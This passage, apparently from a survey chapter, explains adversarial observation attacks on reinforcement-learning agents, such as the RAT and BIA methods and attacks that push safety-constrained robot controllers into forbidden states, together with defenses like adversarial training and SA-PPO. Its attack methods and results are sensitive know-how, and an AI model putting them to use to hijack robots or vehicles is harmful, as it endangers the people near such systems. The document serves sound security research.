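RAT uses the learned reward to train its target policy, called an *intention policy*. This is an ordinary agent that carries out the behavior the attacker wants, with no victim involved. CopyCAT's attacker also needs a target policy, but must have one ready before the attack.

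A second network, the adversary, learns to falsify observations so that the victim acts as the intention policy would. Let $\nu_\alpha$ be the adversary, with weights $\alpha$, and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ the intention policy. The adversary minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[h(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((\pi\circ\nu_\alpha)(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{int}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the attacked victim's actions with those of the intention policy. The adversary learns from gradients that pass through the victim's network, as in the attack by Tretschk et al.

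A third network learns the factor $h(s)$, a weight for each state. In CopyCAT's experiments, an attack could match most of the target's actions without reaching the target's score, since some moments matter far more than others. RAT's weights are meant to focus the adversary's training on those moments. After each update, Bai and colleagues calculate how well the attacked victim now performs under the learned reward. A state's weight rises if improving the match there also improves this result, and falls if it makes the result worse.

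Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradients of the adversary's loss and the weighting network's loss both approach zero. Training therefore settles, but the resulting attack may be poor.

### How often RAT succeeded

Bai and colleagues tested RAT in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. In some tests, the attacker had to make the arm move an object to a target far from the one it had learned, and succeeded if the object ended within 5 centimeters of the attacker's target. In the others, the attacker had to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window when it had learned to open one.

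They compared RAT with versions of SA-RL and PA-AD adapted to the attacker's goal. One version of each used a reward model learned from as many labels as RAT's, and another used the true reward for the attacker's task. The table averages the published success rates over the eight tasks in each set.

| Attack | Source of the goal | Move an object elsewhere | Do the opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
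| RAT | Preference labels | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL | Preference labels | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL | True reward | 63% | 24% |
| PA-AD | Preference labels | 1% | 26% |
| PA-AD | True reward | 1% | 23% |
| Random noise | None | 0% | 1% |

RAT had the highest success rate in 14 of the 16 tests. In the other two, SA-RL with the true reward did better, most clearly when the arm had to move a window in the first set (99 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for RAT).

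Bai and colleagues attribute the low success rates of SA-RL and PA-AD to their training data, which records the victim's behavior under attack and is at first very different from the behavior the attacker wants. The intention policy gives RAT's adversary a target behavior in each state, so the adversary doesn't have to discover it by chance.

Their tests of RAT's components support this. Without the intention policy, success on four tasks fell from between 81 and 99 percent to between 0 and 22 percent. Removing the learned weights had a much smaller effect. Success fell by 8 and 11 percentage points on the two drawer tasks and by 1 point on one faucet task, and rose by 5 points on the other. The weighting network is the most elaborate part of the method but contributes little to the result.

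A program supplied the labels instead of people, and it was always right. Each attack used between 1,000 and 9,000 labels. To write the program, the researchers needed a rule for which recording was better, and an attacker with that rule already has something close to a reward function. The experiment shows that a few thousand perfect comparisons are enough to convey the goal. People make mistakes and disagree, so the attack might need many more labels from them.

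Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded behavior and predict their next action from a sequence of past events. They show a simulated cheetah made to run backward and a two-legged walker made to balance on one foot. A reward for such a pose would be hard to write, so these cases support the use of preference labels better than the window and drawer tasks do, although they are illustrations rather than measurements.

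### Imitating a demonstration

An attacker that can perform the wanted behavior can record it instead of judging thousands of comparisons. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) bases its Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) on this idea. BIA is also meant to work without the white-box access that CopyCAT and RAT require.

BIA adapts *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns to reproduce an expert's recorded behavior. In one common method, a network called a discriminator is trained to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's, and the learner is rewarded for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The learner normally adjusts its own policy, but the attacker in BIA can change only $\nu$, the rule for choosing false observations, and must use it to make the composite policy $\pi\circ\nu$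 behave like the expert's.

The attacker gets around this by treating the victim as part of the environment, as SA-RL does. The victim's policy is then inside the transition probabilities, which the attacker doesn't have to know, because it can show a false state and see what happens. If the false state $\hat s$ is the attacker's action, and $\hat Q(s,\hat s)$ is the return it can expect afterwards, then the gradient for improving the attack is

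$$\nabla_\theta \hat J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat Q(s,\hat s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\nu_\theta(\hat s\,|\,s)\Big].$$

Here the attacker differentiates only its own network's $\log\nu_\theta$, whereas the gradient for the white-box attack required differentiating the victim's $\log\pi$. The victim affects the result through the returns that the attacker observes.

The attacker's reward is $-\log D(s,a)$, where the discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the attacked victim rather than the demonstrations. If the two sources contribute equal amounts of data and a pair is three times as common in the demonstrations as in the victim's data, an ideal discriminator outputs ¼ and the reward is about 1.39. If the pair is equally common in both, the output is ½ and the reward is about 0.69. If it never occurs in the demonstrations, the output is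 1 and the reward is zero.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The attacker perturbs the victim's observations for a batch of steps and records the true states and the victim's actions.
2. The discriminator trains on this batch and the demonstrations.
3. The attacker's network trains on the rewards that the discriminator assigns to the batch.

Yamabe and colleagues prove that the attack which best matches the target policy also maximizes the reward from the best discriminator. But the discriminator has to keep changing along with the attack. If the victim ever matched the demonstrations perfectly, the best discriminator would output ½ everywhere and every attack would earn the same reward, so a discriminator frozen at that point could not be used to train a new attacker. They also report that the attack gets much weaker if the training of the two networks becomes unbalanced.

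This version of BIA is black-box because the discriminator needs the victim's actions. A second version gives the discriminator pairs of successive states instead, so the attacker doesn't need to see the actions. Yamabe and colleagues call this no-box access, but the attacker can still alter the victim's observations and watch the results throughout training, which took about six hours on a powerful graphics processor in their simulated tests. To attack a physical robot this way, someone would have to train the attack on the robot itself or on an accurate simulation that contained its policy.

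### Making a robot arm do the opposite

Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA on five pairs of opposed Meta-World tasks. The attack had to make a victim trained on one task in a pair perform the other. Reversing the sign of the victim's reward would not have been enough, because Meta-World scores each task by its own formula. For example, a victim trained to close a window can earn very little reward without opening the window.

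The victims learned with PPO. They observed 39 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the object, and the researchers divided each number by its standard deviation during training. The perturbation budget of $\epsilon=0.3$ therefore let the attacker shift all 39 numbers at once, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

The attacker received 20 demonstrations from an agent that had fully learned the attacker's task. Four demonstrations worked nearly as well, but one did not, probably because it couldn't cover the range of starting positions. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that an attacker could record demonstrations by performing the behavior a few times, but they tested only demonstrations from an agent that had learned from the task's reward function.

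The table shows the average episode reward for the attacker's task over 50 episodes and the share of episodes in which the simulator counted the task as complete. This version of SA-RL learned from the true reward for that task. The targeted PGD attack had white-box access and tried at each step to make the victim's action match the target policy's.

| Task to impose | Reward: target policy | Reward: PGD | Reward: BIA | Success: PGD | Success: SA-RL | Success: BIA |
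|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 1,666 | 3,962 | 8% | 100% | 72% |
| Open window | 4,508 | 515 | 566 | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 2,891 | 4,760 | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 953 | 1,556 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 1,092 | 3,316 | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 2,541 | 3,031 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 1,994 | 4,631 | 16% | 98% | 100% |
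| Pull handle | 4,442 | 2,198 | 4,268 | 6% | 92% | 100% |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 640 | 2,043 | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 531 | 3,336 | 0% | 68% | 64% |

Averaged over the ten tasks, BIA and SA-RL each succeeded 58 percent of the time. The no-box version of BIA reached 55 percent, PA-AD 39 percent, PGD 11 percent and random noise 2 percent. On these tasks, then, a handful of demonstrations worked about as well as the full reward function, and hiding the victim's actions from the attacker lowered BIA's success rate by only 3 percentage points. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this small drop to the simulator, in which the same action from the same state always has the same effect, so the attacker can infer the victim's action from the next state.

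Reward alone can overstate how well an attack controls the agent. Meta-World gives partial credit, so BIA earned two-thirds of the target policy's reward for opening the faucet but opened it in only 12 percent of episodes. PGD earned more than half the target policy's reward on the same task but never opened the faucet. Random noise closed the drawer in 22 percent of episodes, so an attack on that task should be judged against this rate.

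### Why step-by-step attacks fall behind

A PGD attacker chooses each false observation only to make the victim's next action resemble the target policy's. When no false observation within the budget produces that action, the attacker uses the one that produces the closest action it can find, then goes on to the next step. Yamabe and colleagues found that the mismatch stayed large in several states along the way, even after PGD had finished its search. Each mismatch takes the arm further from the path the target policy would follow.

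An attacker that has learned from whole episodes can plan for this. If it can't make the arm move straight to the window handle, it may find another approach that needs only actions it can induce. It can also accept a poor match now to reach a position from which the victim is easier to steer. SA-RL and PA-AD also learn from whole episodes, and both had much higher average success than PGD, which supports this explanation.

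Part of the gap may come from how Yamabe and colleagues set up PGD. They gave it 30 steps, each one-thirtieth of the budget, so an observed number could reach the edge of its allowed range only if nearly every step pushed it the same way. Larger steps or several starting points might have found better perturbations. In a separate test, they raised PGD's budget as far as 10 standard deviations, and on some tasks it still did worse than BIA did with 0.3. A budget that large lets the attacker show the victim almost any state, so the budget is unlikely to have been the only obstacle. Either the victim's policy produced no suitable action in any state, or PGD's search got stuck.

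The paper's claim that PGD earned significantly less than BIA on every task is too strong. On opening the window, PGD earned 515 and BIA earned 566, but rewards for single episodes varied by more than 500 in both cases. Their success rates were 8 and 12 percent, or four and six episodes out of 50. On opening the faucet, PGD's reward of 2,541 was close to no-box BIA's 2,718 and far above SA-RL's 1,448. A step-by-step attack can therefore earn as much as a learned one when neither can make the victim complete the task and most of the reward is partial credit.

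### Targets that resisted every attack

No attack made the victim open the drawer in any of its 50 episodes, and none made it open the window more than 12 percent of the time. A true success rate as high as 6 or 7 percent could plausibly produce no successes in 50 episodes. Yamabe and colleagues explain that the victim's usual behavior differs more from the target behavior in these tasks than in the others. They say the same about locking the door, though BIA made the victim do that half the time.

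This could make a target unreachable, as in the corridor example, because a victim that has never pulled a drawer may not pull one in any state the attacker can show it. Yamabe and colleagues also found that, with small budgets, some attacks on the window-closing and drawer-closing tasks succeeded completely and others failed completely, depending on the starting state. They suspect that some starting states require actions the victim rarely takes.

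The distance between the two behaviors can't fully explain how often an attack succeeds. Making a window-opening agent close the window involves the same two skills as the reverse attack, so the two should be about equally hard if only distance mattered. But BIA succeeded 72 percent of the time in one direction and 12 percent in the other. It probably matters more whether the victim has learned the particular movements the attacker needs.

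Demonstrations from a half-trained agent didn't help BIA with opening the window either. That agent earned a reward of 2,076 on the task, but the victim earned 585, about the same as with expert demonstrations. For closing the window, the victim's reward was close to the demonstrating agent's at every skill level the researchers tried.

RAT's results make it doubtful that these targets are inherently unreachable. In tests by Bai and colleagues, RAT made victims open the drawer 85.5 percent of the time and the window 77.5 percent of the time. Yamabe and colleagues did not include RAT in their comparison, and the two sets of results are not comparable enough to combine. The victims learned with different algorithms, SAC and PPO. On the eight opposite tasks that both papers tested, SA-RL with the true reward succeeded 24 percent of the time in one paper and 49 percent in the other, so something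 besides the attacker's method made a large difference. A direct test would run RAT and BIA on the same victims with the same budget. Calculating the best possible attack would settle whether the targets are reachable, but a model with 39 continuous numbers per state is far too large for the exact methods.

### Using a target policy to change the score

An attacker can also raise a victim's return by steering it. Yamabe and colleagues trained some victims only partway, to represent robots that a designer deliberately keeps slow for safety, then attacked them using demonstrations of faster movement. BIA raised the return of a one-legged hopper from 1,405 to 3,198 and that of the four-legged Ant from 3,027 to 4,423. Monitoring only for falling rewards would not have detected either attack.

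SA-RL did better than BIA on Ant and on the two-legged HalfCheetah, where the victim received more reward than the target policy. Yamabe and colleagues point out that an attacker rewarded for speed can leave the victim alone when it is already moving well. BIA keeps correcting the victim to match the demonstrations, which can disrupt a stable gait. However, BIA did slightly better on the hopper.

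In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) used a target policy only to lower the victim's return. They first trained a "deceptive policy" $\pi^-$ from scratch to earn as little reward as possible. They then used FGSM or PGD to perturb the victim's observations so that it imitated $\pi^-$, minimizing the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at each step. This second stage requires white-box access.

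They use a small grid world to explain why an attacker benefits from having a destination. The agent's best path, which leads to a prize, and its worst path, which leads to a trap, pass through the same cell and turn right there. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it turn elsewhere, so it misses both the prize and the trap. To steer the agent into the trap, the attacker has to let it make some of its usual moves.

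On three of four simulated locomotion tasks, with $\epsilon$ between 0.07 and 0.15, the two-stage attack left PPO victims with lower returns than SA-RL did. On Hopper, for example, the return fell to 112, compared with 637 under SA-RL. On Ant, the return was −841 under the two-stage attack and −493 under SA-RL, but Zhang and colleagues had reported −872 for SA-RL, so the advantage there may depend on how well each attacker was trained. In Atari games, the PGD version reduced a DQN agent's average score from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 9,402 to 14 in Qbert, though each average covers only five episodes.

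Here a step-by-step PGD attack was highly effective, while in Meta-World it mostly failed, probably in large part because the attacker's goals differed. Many ways of playing Space Invaders score nothing, so the attack can succeed even if the victim imitates the deceptive policy badly, whereas a robot arm has to imitate a drawer-opening policy well to open the drawer. Qiaoben and colleagues measured the victims' scores, not how closely they followed the deceptive policy. Their results therefore show that a target policy is useful for lowering a victim's score, but not that the victims behaved like it.

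Their theory also shows how demanding close imitation is. They prove a limit on how far the victim's return under attack can exceed that of the deceptive policy. If the deceptive policy is the worst possible and $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is about

$$C\,\big(100\,\beta_1+14{,}000\,\sqrt{\beta_0}\,\big),$$

where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ measure the largest remaining mismatch between the two policies in any state, and $C$ reflects how much the mismatched actions can matter. The guarantee therefore means little unless the victim matches the deceptive policy almost perfectly in every state, and the low scores that the researchers observed owe more to how easy it is to lose than to this bound.

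### Large budgets and camera images

The success rates for RAT and BIA come from simulators, where the attacker reads the true state directly and can falsify every part of the observation. BIA's budget of 0.3 standard deviations is also generous, since shifting the observed position of a window handle by that much could make a gripper miss it. When Yamabe and colleagues varied the budget from 0.05 to 0.5, the attacker's reward rose with it, so the success rates at 0.3 are weak evidence of how well an attacker with a much smaller budget would do.

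Images are harder to attack without the victim's weights. Yamabe and colleagues compared attacks in MiniGrid, a simple maze game, on victims that they had again trained only partway. The attacker tried to make them reach the exit more efficiently. The table shows the average reward in the 8-by-8 maze, where the target policy earned 0.96. For image observations, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 gray levels out of 255.

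| What the victim observes | No attack | SA-RL (black-box) | BIA (black-box) | PA-AD (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Color image | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

All three attacks brought the victim close to the target policy's reward when it observed coordinates, but only PA-AD did so when it observed images. Results in the larger 16-by-16 maze followed the same pattern. PA-AD's success with the same budget shows that the victim could be steered through its images. SA-RL and BIA had to learn whole images by trial and error, and SA-RL had already failed at this in Atari games. SEBA's shadow critic might narrow this gap, but SEBA was not tested on imposing a full target policy.

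## Steering safety-constrained controllers into forbidden states

An attacker may not care exactly where a robot ends up as long as it breaks a safety rule. The target is then a whole region, such as every state in which a car exceeds the speed limit. Designers who want an agent to stay out of such a region can use *constrained reinforcement learning*, which keeps safety separate from reward. The agent receives a cost $c$ whenever it breaks the rule, and training looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $\kappa$:

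$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\kappa .$$

Here $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost. Lagrangian training, a common method, subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ when the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still break the rule occasionally.

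### Why a higher score can mean a broken rule

A constraint matters only if breaking it would earn more reward. For example, a car rewarded for speed would earn more without a speed limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the constraint. Every tempting policy must break the constraint, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one that does.

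An attacker can therefore cause violations just by raising the victim's return. If the victim follows the best safe policy and false observations make it earn more, the composite policy is tempting and must exceed the safety limit. Monitoring for a drop in return would not reveal the attack. However, a less well-trained victim may be able to earn more within the limit, so a higher return alone doesn't prove a violation.

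Liu and colleagues also prove that the best safe policy has an average cost exactly at the limit, provided the agent may choose at random which policy to follow at the start of each episode. Suppose a safe policy has an average cost of 2, the limit is 5, and a tempting policy costs 182. If the agent followed the tempting policy in one episode out of 60, its average cost would be exactly 5 and its average return would be higher, so the original policy was not the best. In theory, any attack that raises the best policy's cost therefore puts it over the limit. The agents in the experiments had some margin, with average costs below 2 in four of six tasks and a limit of 5.

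### Two attacks on six tasks

The *maximum-cost attack* picks the false observation that leads to the action with the highest expected future cost:

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_c^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The *maximum-reward attack* is the same except that it uses $Q_r^\pi$, the expected future reward. Both attacks are white-box because the attacker follows gradients through the victim's policy and its critics, the networks that estimate these Q-values. In both, the attacker chooses each perturbation without planning ahead.

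In the Run tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running fast along a corridor and incurs costs for leaving it or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted zone. The table gives reward and cost per episode for agents trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO, averaged over 50 episodes for each of five training runs.

| Task | Budget | Steps | No attack (reward / cost) | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
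|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 200 | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 100 | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 200 | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 300 | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 300 | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 300 | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

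On Car-Run, the attack raised the reward by 11 percent while the car broke the rules for most of the episode. Forbidden speeds are an easy target because they are just beyond the victim's normal speeds, like the cell next to the agent's goal in the corridor example.

The maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attack on three tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that each attack's strength depends on how accurate its critic is. The cost critic may well be less accurate, because a victim that rarely breaks the rule provides few examples of what leads to a violation.

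The maximum-reward attack sometimes lowered the victim's reward, by 34 percent on Car-Circle and 83 percent on Drone-Circle. An attack that truly maximized reward could never lower it, since it could always show the victim the real observation, so this one must have relied on inaccurate estimates of its perturbations' effects. The cost it caused also varied with the victim's training. On Car-Run, the cost was 25 for agents trained with FOCOPS and 14 for agents trained with CVPO, two other safe-learning algorithms.

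### What a test based on return misses

Liu and colleagues also ran a reward-lowering attack on four of the tasks. It cut the reward from 703 to 498 on Ant-Run and by more than half on Ant-Circle. The average cost stayed at or below 1.2 on all four tasks, because a robot that slows down or stops is not speeding. With the same budgets, the maximum-reward attack caused costs of 79 to 184 on these tasks.

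To find out whether an agent can be steered into forbidden states, a tester has to use attacks that aim for the forbidden region and measure how often the agent's true state enters it. A tester who used only the reward-lowering attack would conclude that the agents stayed safe. Return under attack can't rule out steering, so a tester who used the maximum-reward attack but recorded only the return would see higher scores and conclude the same.

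### Finding the forbidden region in recordings of safe behavior

The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* has 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior and its own copy of the task, including the reward. It has no access to the victim's network or critics and doesn't know the safety rule. It prepares the attack without querying the victim, but during the attack it must read each true observation and replace it.

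The attacker infers the rule from what the recordings leave out. It trains its own agent on the task and a network $\hat c$ that gives low scores to states from the recordings and high scores to states its agent visits. States that earn reward but never appear in the recordings are probably forbidden. The attacker then penalizes its agent for visiting high-scoring states and repeats the process once. The finished agent, $\hat\pi$, stands in for the victim. With a model $f$ that predicts the next observation, the attacker searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes

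$$\hat c\big(f(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big),$$

and adds it to the victim's observation in the hope that the victim will respond as $\hat\pi$ does.

The researchers tested this on four Bullet tasks (the simulated robot tasks that Liu and colleagues used) and on the MetaDrive driving simulator. At the largest budget, the average cost on Car-Run rose from 0.1 to 257 in episodes of up to 300 steps. In MetaDrive it rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The attack caused more cost than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, and more than both critic-based attacks in seven.

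Much of the damage didn't depend on finding the right region. In a separate test on Car-Circle that used the victim's gradients, the learned score led to a cost of 101. Scores trained on shuffled labels, which contain no information about safety, still led to a cost of 53, and random noise led to 39.

An attacker can also use recordings from another safe controller. In 33 tests, the median attack of this kind caused about as much cost as one based on the victim's own recordings. Withholding a controller's recordings therefore offers little protection if others have published theirs for the same task. Adding noise to published recordings didn't reliably help either.

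Total cost can be misleading too. As the budget on Drone-Circle grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step nearly tripled, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 percent. The total cost fell at the larger budgets because the drone had less time to break the rule.

The researchers also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They altered its measured speed and turning rate and the numbers a network had computed from its camera image, but not the image itself. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of the 20 runs without an attack. However, the robot's safety rule limited its speed and turning rate, and its reward penalized leaving the track. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can make a physical robot fail, but not that it can steer the robot into forbidden states while its reward stays high.

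### Attacking part of a team

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that cooperate for a shared reward under safety limits. The attacker falsifies the observations of only some of them. The others can compensate, for example by braking when a neighboring car swerves, which the researchers call cooperative resistance. Their attack, MinMax, allows for this when it chooses actions for the compromised agents:

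$$\max_{a_{\mathcal M}}\ \min_{\nu_{\mathcal U}}\ Q\big(s,\,a_{\mathcal M},\,a_{\mathcal U}+\nu_{\mathcal U}\big).$$

Here $a_{\mathcal M}$ are the compromised agents' actions, $a_{\mathcal U}$ the other agents' usual actions, and $\nu_{\mathcal U}$ the small corrections those other agents might make. $Q$ can be the cost critic or the reward critic. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent to find false observations that produce the chosen actions. This requires the global state and white-box access to the policies and critics.

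In one task, six agents control two simulated robot hands that turn objects, and the team incurs a cost when one finger moves too far. The table shows results with three compromised agents, a budget of 0.06 and the cost-critic version of MinMax. Each row is a team trained with a different safe-learning algorithm.

| Victim | Reward: no attack → MinMax | Cost: no attack | Cost: random noise | Cost: MinMax |
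|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 → 538 | 66 | 129 | 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 → 627 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 → 635 | 7 | 8 | 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 → 552 | 27 | 47 | 47 |

Reward was slightly higher under attack for every team. But for MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise caused almost the same cost as MinMax. For those two teams, the planning helped only by preserving the reward, which noise reduced by 5 to 8 percent. MinMax also raised costs only slightly more than the ordinary maximum-cost attack did, with a difference of 2.8 to 7.2 across the four teams.

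Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra cost from one attacked step. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, $m$. One factor of $m$ comes from how far the attacker can shift the team's joint behavior, and the other from how much the compromised agents' actions can affect the cost. The actual extra cost can grow more slowly. Going from one compromised agent to three multiplies the bound by nine, but in this task it multiplied the extra cost by only 1.6 to 3.2.

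As a defense, the researchers suggest comparing a critic's predicted cost with the actual cost, and raising an alarm if cost rises while reward looks normal. The monitor would need its own reliable measurements, since an attacker who controls the agents' observations could otherwise deceive it too.

### Training against the two attacks

Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the extra cost that an attack on a single agent can cause. The bound depends on how sharply the agent's action probabilities change with its observations, and it is too loose to show that their agents are safe. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step, it guarantees an extra cost below 5 only if a false observation can shift the action probabilities by no more than about 0.006 percentage points.

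Their practical defense is a form of adversarial training. The agent collects experience while the maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack perturbs its observations, and Lagrangian training then keeps the cost of this attacked behavior within the limit. The perturbation budget starts small and grows during training, because a strong attack early on could stop the agent from exploring. The table shows each agent's reward without an attack and the higher of its costs under the two attacks.

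| Task | Reward: undefended | Reward: trained on max-reward | Reward: trained on max-cost | Cost: undefended | Cost: trained on max-reward | Cost: trained on max-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 498 | 506 | 184 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 226 | 263 | 79 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 596 | 615 | 121 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 275 | 270 | 89 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 358 | 310 | 24 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
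| Ant-Circle | 187 | 123 | 122 | 81 | 5.7 | 9.0 |

Training on the maximum-reward attack removed most of the cost but reduced the clean reward by 11 to 49 percent. Three of the six agents still went slightly over the limit of 5.

Liu and colleagues argue that an agent that stays within the limit under the maximum-cost attack is safe against every attack with the same budget. This is true of the worst possible attack, but they trained with an approximation of it. The six agents trained against this approximation kept their cost to 3 or less when they faced it again, but the maximum-reward attack pushed five of them above 5.

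*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tested the defended agents that Liu and colleagues had released. The attack budget was 0.10, two to four times the budgets listed for the agents' training. On Car-Circle, adversarial training lowered the cost only from 97 to about 66. On Drone-Run, the cost rose from 66 to 108 for the agent trained on the maximum-cost attack and to 210 for the one trained on the maximum-reward attack. These figures come from one agent per defense and task, so they don't show how the method performs on average.

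Agents trained with policy smoothing did better in the same test. One version, which used the maximum-cost attack to choose the nearby observations, had a cost of 0.8 on Car-Circle. But Liu and colleagues had measured a cost of 91 for agents trained this way, under an attack with half the budget and full access to the victim. The low figure may therefore reflect the weakness of the attack more than the safety of the policy.

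Staying further from the limit is a simpler form of protection. Some Car-Run agents trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly than the undefended agent and earned 7 to 15 percent less reward. At perturbation budgets up to 0.10, they incurred no cost, even when the attacker could use their gradients. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the undefended agent.

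## Robust training and what it costs in return

False observations do harm only by changing the victim's actions, so one defense is to train the victim to act almost identically on every observation in $B(s)$. In the paper that introduced the SA-MDP, Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can reduce the value of such a policy by only a limited amount. Several later defenses against reward-lowering attacks use this idea, and others address weaknesses it leaves.

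### How much value an attack can take

The limit depends on the *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$ between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If a Pong agent moves up with probability 0.70 on the true screen and 0.69 on a false one, and the missing 0.01 goes to "down", the distance is 0.01. With $V_{\min}$ as the value under the worst adversary and $R_{\max}$ as the largest reward, positive or negative, for a single step, the bound is

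$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-V_{\min}(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is 9,900 and $\alpha$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$.

A short argument gives almost the same number and shows why it is so large. Suppose the attack changes the victim's action with probability at most $\delta$ at each step. Counting from step 0, the chance that it has changed any action by step $t$ is at most $(t+1)\delta$. Until the first change, the attacked episode is identical to the clean one. After it, each reward can differ by at most $2R_{\max}$. The discounted loss is therefore at most

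$$2R_{\max}\,\delta\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(t+1)\gamma^t=\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}=20{,}000\,\delta\,R_{\max}.$$

The square appears because the attacker has many chances to change an action and each change can affect every later reward.

With this discount factor, every value lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce the value by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound is below $200R_{\max}$ only if the largest change in action probabilities is below about 1 percent. If rewards are never negative, the threshold is about 0.5 percent. The bound also uses the largest change across all states, including states the victim never visits. A policy that exceeds the threshold may still be safe, but the bound can't be used to show that.

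For a DQN agent, which doesn't randomize, the distance is either 0 or 1. If no false observation changes the agent's action in any state, attacks have no effect. If one changes it in even a single state, the bound allows a loss far greater than is possible. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to smooth a policy than as a guarantee for a trained agent.

### SA-PPO and SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into penalties that they added to the usual training objectives. In SA-PPO, the robot draws its action from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the random spread around it, is the same in every state. The total variation distance is hard to compute directly, but it is never more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and the KL divergence between two such distributions has a simple form. It is half the squared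 distance between their means, measured in units of the random spread. The penalty adds this quantity over the states the agent visits:

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

If a false observation shifts a single motor command by $d$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is $d^2/2$ and the total variation distance is at most $d/2$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this calculation gives an informative bound only if $d$ stays below about 0.02 in every state. SA-PPO doesn't guarantee this, because it penalizes a sum over visited states, which can be small even if the action changes a lot in one of them.

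To compute the penalty, the training program has to find the false observation that changes the action most. Ordinary gradient ascent can't start from the true observation, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues tried adding random noise to the gradient steps. They also tried *convex relaxation*, which calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output can move anywhere in $B(s)$. If part of a network computes $2x_1-3x_2$ and each input can move by up to 0.1, its output can move by at most 0.5. The program carries limits like this through all the layers and penalizes the limit on the final output, which also restricts how much the output can actually change.

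SA-DQN has to keep the preferred action $a^*(s)$ ahead of all the others on every false observation:

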